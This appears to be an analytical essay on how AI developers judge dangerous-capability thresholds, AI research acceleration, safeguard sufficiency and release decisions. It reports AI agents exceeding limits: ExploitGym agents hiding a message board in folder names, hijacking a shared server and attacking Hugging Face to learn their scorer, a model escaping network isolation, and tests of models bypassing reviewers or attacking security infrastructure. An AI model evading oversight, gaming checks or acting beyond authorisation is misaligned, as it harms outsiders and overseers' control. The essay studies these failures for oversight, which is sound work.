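Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but disputes Anthropic's finding on AI research. He asks what result would have changed the finding on CB-2, and asks the same about the company's higher threshold for cyberattacks. He describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

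Anthropic comes closest to explaining what would meet the CB-2 threshold when it lists the model's failings. If a model could tell workable plans from unworkable ones and recognise when an idea was new, the main reasons for finding that it had not reached CB-2 would no longer apply. Reviewers can use the list to decide what to watch for, but not to judge how much improvement would be enough. A feasibility score of 3 was too low, and it is unclear whether a 5 would also have been too low.

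For its Critical threshold in biology, which covers help for experts trying to develop a new threat, OpenAI uses four prediction tasks based largely on unpublished laboratory data. It sets a warning score for each task, and consulted 14 outside experts on three of the four scores.

| Prediction task | Astra's best score | Warning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well virus variants assemble | 0.53 | 0.60 |
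| How changes to a protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which cells a virus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These numbers show that Astra fell short, and by how much. OpenAI admits that the warning scores are preliminary and were difficult to choose. Its standard is clearer than Anthropic's, but its test is less direct because the tasks are much further from weapons development than Anthropic's exercise is.

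Before its next exercise, Anthropic could write down that a feasibility score of 6 from any team would mean it could not rule out CB-2. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and graders who knew it might be tempted to adjust their scores to land on one side of it. Reviewers could still depart from this standard, but they would have to explain why.

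## A worked case: the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

While thresholds for weapons and cyberattack describe what a model could do to the outside world, the threshold for AI research describes a change in the developer's own pace. If Juniper helps staff build its successor faster, the evidence is in how quickly the company's models improve, which also depends on new hires, more computing power and better ideas.

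Developers track this capability because faster research would bring other dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to build safeguards. In the extreme case, *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could either fully automate AI research or make the company's overall progress twice as fast. In its amended S-1, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic explains that the threshold applies where the company would "observe or expect" the acceleration, so a forecast can be enough.

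OpenAI's 2025 framework calls the same risk AI self-improvement and sets two levels for it. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It is also Critical if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

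That last condition is easier to verify than a forecast, but it would be met late. After three months at five times the old pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. Anthropic's version should give an earlier warning, though it depends much more on the forecasters' judgement.

Either company would struggle to tell when it had crossed its threshold. Nobody can rerun 2026 at Anthropic without Claude to see how fast the company would have gone, and no earlier company has gone through a comparable change. A speedup would also take months to show in the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the recent trend in the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and the index now rises only about 1.1 points a month faster. If individual models typically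 land three points above or below their trend, the change would be too small to distinguish from that variation after two months, but hard to miss after five, when it would be nearly six points.

### Measuring a company's pace

The simplest way to measure the speed-up is to ask staff. In November 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3, according to a post reproduced in *wunan's Shortform*. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about 4 times for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By autumn, users of the company's best internal model estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times. The Indian Express reported that this was double what staff had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

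These answers are probably too high. Anthropic itself expected the true figure in March to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

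METR has also run trials in which open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A later trial, which METR (2026) described in February, suggested that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though neither result clearly differed from no effect. METR warns that the true benefit could be much higher, because the trial may have missed the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. Anthropic's March poll could also understate one benefit, work that nobody would have attempted without AI, because it covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

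Even an accurate survey wouldn't show how fast the company's research is progressing, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about a 40-fold increase in staff productivity, roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that making staff work about 5 times faster would be enough, and that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8 times.

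To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose that

overall speed-up = (speed-up in staff work)ᵏ

and choose k to fit each estimate of what a doubling requires:

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if staff are 4 times faster | Overall speed-up if staff are 12 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
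| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The formula is crude, and the 12-times figure covers only users of the best model. But the same survey answer can mean that Anthropic is well below the threshold or well above it, depending on a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

Counts of output have a similar problem. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa infers more from the number, though others at METR dispute his view. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, that work would limit how much code engineers could produce, however fast they coded. For example, if coding had taken half of their time, instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise means either that other work is a weaker bottleneck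 than this or that much of the new code is less valuable.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". By August 2026 this was 26%, a figure that one critic, quoted by Mowshowitz, uses to criticize the company. The estimate could be too high because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because Claude may lead the easier tasks. It also doesn't measure the speed of the other 74%, which people lead but may do much faster with Claude's help. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went no faster than before, the research overall would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

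Research tasks measure the models more directly. In one, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But people had set the goal and the scoring method, and models do best at this kind of research work.

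Anthropic also tested judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session off course and asking models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly, the result overstates how well the models compare with people, but it is still useful for comparing models with each other.

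Tasks can also understate progress once models solve nearly all of them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The slope of a capability index avoids most of these problems because it measures the result of the company's research instead of the effort behind it, but it can still overstate practical progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle messy real work much worse than benchmarks imply. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his criticism applies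 only indirectly to the AECI.

A slope can also understate how much today's models help. Juniper's help in building new models can't affect the index until those models are ready for testing, so the latest scores partly reflect the help staff got from older models.

### August to November 2026

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw the private report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than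 two".

In the Mythos 5.1 system card of 1 September, Anthropic described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends" and the risk as low. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic found no sustained doubling, although Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card. In a later card for one of its small Haiku models, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

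METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

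The main public evidence was the 1.9-fold rise in the slope of the AECI. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

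METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is good, but the redactions leave outsiders arguing mostly about the index.

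That argument is partly about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Anthropic's threshold counts only the part due to AI, and AI's share stays at 80%, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to cross it.

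nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company began large-scale training of models to reason before they answer. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to explain this. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, so perhaps the same advance in training simply reached Anthropic later.

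This is a serious alternative, and the slope alone can't rule it out. METR's surveys and interviews suggest that AI played a large role, but they have the weaknesses described above. If the change came from a single advance in training, the slope should stay roughly where it is, but if AI is driving the change, the slope should steepen again as the models get better.

dprkay finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. The lasting acceleration would then be clearly less than twofold.

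### How one estimate supports two answers

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said in the system card that it believed internal use of the model did not "accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz objects that the estimate was 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits gave 2 or more. A refit repeats the calculation, typically on a slightly different sample of the data, to see how much the result changes.

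Mowshowitz calls this "their" estimate without saying whose it is. It is most likely Anthropic's, since he gives it while discussing the company's system card and METR published a wider interval. The estimate is of a slope, which describes a series of models rather than Mythos 5.2 alone. The AECI results in the card include a stronger internal model, which Mowshowitz takes to be the one METR calls Model 4. He identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of the earlier Model 3.

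Anthropic could reasonably say that its acceleration was probably below two, since 68 of the 100 refits gave a value below two, but it could not rule out two, because the other 32 were at or above it and the interval extends to 2.28. An interval with the same proportional width would have fallen entirely below two only if the central estimate had been about 1.65 or less.

Reviewers still have to choose which standard to apply. Suppose they treat 32 in 100 as the probability that the company had crossed the line. By the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, they should find "not crossed" only if a miss would be less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a very low estimate of the harm from missing the start of runaway AI research. Anthropic would have treated the threshold as met under the standard it applied to Opus 4 in 2025, when doubt alone was enough.

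The figure of 32 is imprecise, since another 100 independent refits might easily give 25 or 40. Refits also capture only the uncertainty within one method, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that the choice of method matters more. Depending on that choice, a doubling can look more or less likely than 32%.

The word "expect" makes "not crossed" even harder to defend. The rate has to rise only another 6% to get from 1.88 to two, so anyone who thought the next model would help researchers at least slightly more than Mythos 5.2 had reason to expect a doubling.

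### Anthropic's determination

The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, which it had first published on 26 October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The company now said it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and its forecasts for later models, and did not claim to have seen a doubling with its existing models.

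The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic was judging one model in the system card and the direction of the whole company in the S-1. After testing an early version of Mythos 5.2, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, which supports the system card on that point.

But if Anthropic expected a doubling on 10 November, it almost certainly expected one on 9 November. Someone who read only the card would have thought that the company had not yet reached the threshold. Investors can sue over a prospectus that omits something important, so the company's lawyers may be partly responsible for the clearer statement.

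Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has already met the threshold on present evidence and should treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached it. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to Ajeya Cotra of METR, too, that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

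Mowshowitz also suggests that Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under two, because the early version that METR tested was stronger at AI research. This seems unlikely to have worked. The threshold concerns the company's own progress, and weakening the released model would not slow staff who could still use a stronger one.

Meeting the threshold now obliges Anthropic to do much less than before. Under earlier versions of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced this automatic trigger with more flexible responses. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense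 if competitors were "blazing ahead". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has defended the changes as necessary flexibility.

Anthropic must still publish its periodic risk reports, and McCandlish promised another report on the company's pace, its position under the policy and new steps on safety and security. The 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model is harder to apply here, because Anthropic's determination in November was about models it had not yet built.

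The company also has a strong reason to keep accelerating AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. The staff who judge this threshold are therefore deciding whether to treat a capability as dangerous when the company has told investors it needs that capability.

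## Who signs off, and how they judge whether safeguards are enough

Once reviewers treat a model as having crossed a threshold, they must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive makes it with one other officer. Both chief executives are also responsible for their company's revenue.

### Who decides

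| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Subject experts, in a risk report | Staff, in a safety case |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually some outside experts | Internal and outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies |
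| Can overrule | Board of directors | Board of directors, through its general authority | Google's senior management, presumably |

Suppose Juniper is an OpenAI model that has reached High in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways Juniper could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

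The group has little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements about safeguards at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, so apparently the group doesn't review all of them.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor.

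At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the scaling policy. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

Anthropic's board and trust usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it. Under the company's policy, both must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create. For releases between risk reports, the officer approves decisions.

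The same officer interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. Anthropic's staff can complain to another executive instead, and a board member must also receive any complaint about the officer. At least 200 employees can also read the unredacted risk report.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. The February 2025 version of its framework left approval to corporate governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not name a person with the final say.

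### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin updated the article on 18 August.

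In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This matters most for dangers that cross subjects, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A cybersecurity group might study a model's hacking skill while nobody studies how that skill combines with the model's other behaviour. OpenAI still has people responsible for every subject, namely Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, but it is less clear whether they have enough staff to study the risks together in depth.

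### What counts as enough

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company does not define this with a number, and its reviewers have no record of such harms from which to calculate one. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

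A simple formula shows which parts of the risk reviewers can measure:

severe harms per year = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a successful attempt leads to severe harm

Red-teamers can estimate what share of misuse attempts get past the safeguards. Monitoring gives some idea of the number of attempts, though some go undetected. The chance that a successful attempt leads to severe harm is mostly a guess. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse Juniper, and 1% get through. If one success in 1,000 leads to severe harm, we should expect one such harm per century, but if one in 50 does, we should expect one every five years. Two reviewers who agree about every test result could therefore still disagree about the risk by a factor of 20.

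OpenAI divides the problem into smaller claims. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm with Juniper, staff could argue that those users can't get dangerous help from it, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To show that Juniper won't cause severe harm by itself, staff could argue that it can't act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that the system around it would stop it. For each safeguard, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. They might measure how quickly the company fixes a new jailbreak or how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection.

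This improves on rerunning the capability tests with safeguards switched on, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. A low score would mostly reflect refusals, which a jailbreak might get around.

Reviewers still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Anthropic's executives must explain whether the benefits of their models justify the risks. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since no safeguard reduces the risk to zero, but a company can almost always find large benefits in its own product.

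Whether safeguards are enough can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This can make sense for one company, but the risks add up when many companies reason this way. If ten companies each add one point of risk, each can truthfully say that nine of the ten points would exist without it. This may be why Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve decisions based on such arguments.

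### Astra's safeguards

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards had to address the danger that people could use Astra to attack well-protected systems and the danger that Astra could take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

To measure protection against misuse, OpenAI tried to jailbreak Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

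Still, if each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a nearly 60% chance that at least one would work. Refusals alone don't meet OpenAI's stated standard that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" this misuse, even if a typical attacker is worse at writing jailbreaks than OpenAI's testers.

The decision therefore depended on other safeguards. Classifiers scan for cyber abuse, Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and staff investigate suspicious use afterwards. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for these safeguards in its announcement and promised more details in the system card.

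To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. It added honeypots (tempting targets that test whether a model will misbehave), which gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

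Neither model had cyber safeguards, so the test measured how the models were inclined to behave. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not avoided the honeypots simply by giving up.

### A test built from the last failure

The honeypot result is good evidence that Astra would not repeat the Hugging Face attack in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of unauthorised action. Suppose repeats of known failures make up half of the danger from a model, and new kinds of failure the other half. If training prevents 95% of the repeats and has no effect on the new kinds, it removes less than half of the total danger. A reviewer who saw only the fall from 56% to zero might think the training had removed nearly all of the danger.

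How far the result generalises depends on what Astra learned. It might have learned only to leave security infrastructure alone when an exploit task gets difficult, or to stay within the limits people set, which should help in many other situations. OpenAI says it trained for this broader habit, and another of its tests offers some support.

That test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked an agent's action during ordinary office work. The agent can stop, find a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a configuration mistake to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counts retrying and bypassing as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Office work is different from writing exploits, so good behaviour in both suggests Astra learned something general.

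But in both tests, the model faces a boundary that somebody has already set up. A model could respect every such boundary and still do harm where nobody had thought to put one. New kinds of failure do occur. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past network isolation that the company had rebuilt after the Hugging Face attack, which led to an 11-day halt.

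OpenAI could check how well the lesson generalises by asking people who had seen neither the incident report nor the training data to design tests with new temptations. One test might leave another customer's password in a file, and another might let an agent finish sooner by deleting a colleague's work. If Astra misbehaved in 0% of the tests based on the incident and 5% of the new ones, reviewers would know that the original result was too optimistic. The new tests would lose much of their value once OpenAI had trained against them, so it would need to keep adding more.

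### Three models, three outcomes

OpenAI released Astra generally but at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly, giving the whole model only to selected organisations through a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing. The news site gentic.news notes a controversy over whether Anthropic published its safety analysis late relative to when outsiders first received the model.

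OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Model | Who got access | Evidence that seems to have mattered most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with limits on cyber work | Critical cyber ability, but no out-of-bounds attempts in the honeypot test |
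| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Strong cyber ability that attackers could misuse |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside customers | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope |

Cyber ability alone doesn't explain these outcomes, since OpenAI released Astra after rating it Critical. The difference between Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be how well they stayed within limits. Anthropic's main concern with Mythos Preview was probably misuse, given that it later kept Mythos 5 from general release until stronger safeguards were ready.

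Restricting access is a sensible response to misuse, since a bank's security team is unlikely to attack a power company with Mythos Preview. But choosing trustworthy customers does little to stop a model that exceeds its authority on its own, because the model could attack somebody even while doing a harmless task for the bank. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra only to selected organisations would therefore have been a poor solution.

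Access limits can also fail. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The key worked for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for two of them. A report from outside the company alerted Anthropic, which says it then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

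It is hard to tell how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to release. A model that leaves its scope in one task out of five is unreliable, and so is one that does it in one out of 500 if it can break into almost anything. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on how often a model may leave its scope. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it evidently thought that version met its standards.

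SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes another model that Anthropic has not released, but a company may withhold a model for commercial reasons rather than safety. Its staff may also be using the model, so withholding it does not remove the risk from internal use.

### Safeguards that were switched off

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted to several failures that had little to do with how well its safeguards worked when they were on. The most serious was an 11-month gap in its biology filters. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and alert logging on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Around 50,000 contractors used these platforms and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models.

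Outside firms had recruited and vetted these contractors. Clubic reports that many of the firms lacked screening that could stop even an unsophisticated bad actor, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one before April 2026.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the affected exchanges for dangerous biology. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff. All but 62 of the rest were deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a few might have had both harmless and harmful applications. This is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

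Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February risk report, so the executives who approved the report didn't know that some of the safeguards they were judging were off. The company has since raised its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It also now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems that it hasn't found.

When reviewers judge a safeguard, they need to ask where it runs as well as how well it works:

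share of misuse stopped = share of use the safeguard covers × share it stops where it runs

A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but covers only 90% of use, will stop about 89% of dangerous requests overall. It will stop fewer if attackers find the uncovered part, and they have reason to look for it. Red-teaming the filter would give a result close to 99% and not reveal the gap.

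OpenAI tested its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the ones in its products at the time would have prevented it, but the agents in the evaluation were running without them. Claude models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called this "a failure of operational security".

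It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so reviewers may have known about them and accepted them, perhaps because they expected other safeguards to contain the harm.

In another unusual check, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of its risk report before publication, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The 24-minute review found the section honest and broadly faithful to what the company believed, but criticized one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The passage mentioned a data-exclusion mechanism that had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research.

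The criticism was useful because Anthropic could check it against its records. Claude's overall approval is much less useful, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a report that called it safe.

The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but he had not expected the company to disclose them all. His view assumes that the company is not hiding the worst ones, which outsiders can't verify.

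### Should the people who profit decide?

A chief executive can be honest and well informed and still accept too much risk. In the earlier example, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the cutoff for adding safeguards is a 5% chance of danger. Suppose the company bears all the losses from a false alarm but only a tenth of the losses from a miss, with the public bearing the rest. If the chief executive considers only the company's losses, the cutoff rises to about 34%. At a 20% chance of danger, the company would go ahead without the extra safeguards, although the public would be better off with them.

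Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company preparing to sell shares has more reason to avoid such costs and release models on time.

California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds, partly so that cautious companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage.

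The main argument for letting insiders decide is that they know far more. They trained the model, can see the unredacted results, and can run another test if something looks odd. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had to work solely from Anthropic's internal report for their 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Even outsiders who work inside a company face limits. Apollo Research began a four-month assessment at OpenAI in November 2026. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

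Insiders have also made decisions that cost their companies money. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most capable models. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't always determine the decision, but we can't tell from these cases how often it does. The public usually hears about delays, but can't distinguish a release that narrowly passed review from one that passed easily.

Insiders' knowledge is a good reason for them to prepare and explain the evidence. It is a weaker reason for the chief executive to have the final say, because someone could have full access to the evidence without being responsible for revenue. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has that access, but its members depend on the company's leadership for reappointment. Anthropic's trust is more independent, but it usually hears about decisions too late to prevent them.

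Both companies could require approval from an independent body before releasing any model that reaches their highest threshold. This would delay a small number of releases. The body would also need its own technical staff, or it would depend on summaries written by the people whose work it was supposed to check.

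## Gates during training, testing and internal use

The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face acted during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Even an independent body with a veto over releases would therefore have had no say over the model.

A gate at release made sense when models mostly wrote text for the people using them. Juniper can run code, install software and work on a task for days, so it can harm outsiders as soon as its developer gives it tools. It is also least restrained before release, because testers switch off its refusals and classifiers to measure its full ability. A reviewer who first examines Juniper at release sees it with its safeguards on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing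 on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

OpenAI's rules placed few requirements on this period. Its 2025 framework required safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at the Critical level, a rating OpenAI had not yet given any model. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI wrote that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allowed early reviews but did not require them.

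### How isolated agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it had trained to be highly persistent. Each copy of a model worked as a separate agent in its own sandbox, with no direct route to the internet.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), all the agents shared this server, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had treated an agent without direct internet access as isolated, but an agent that can take over a shared service gains that service's network access.

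Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble to tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the flaw in question could not be turned into an attack. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed signs of other agents' activity on the shared server. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started a message board there by writing messages in folder names.

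More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the motive more simply as looking for solutions online. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

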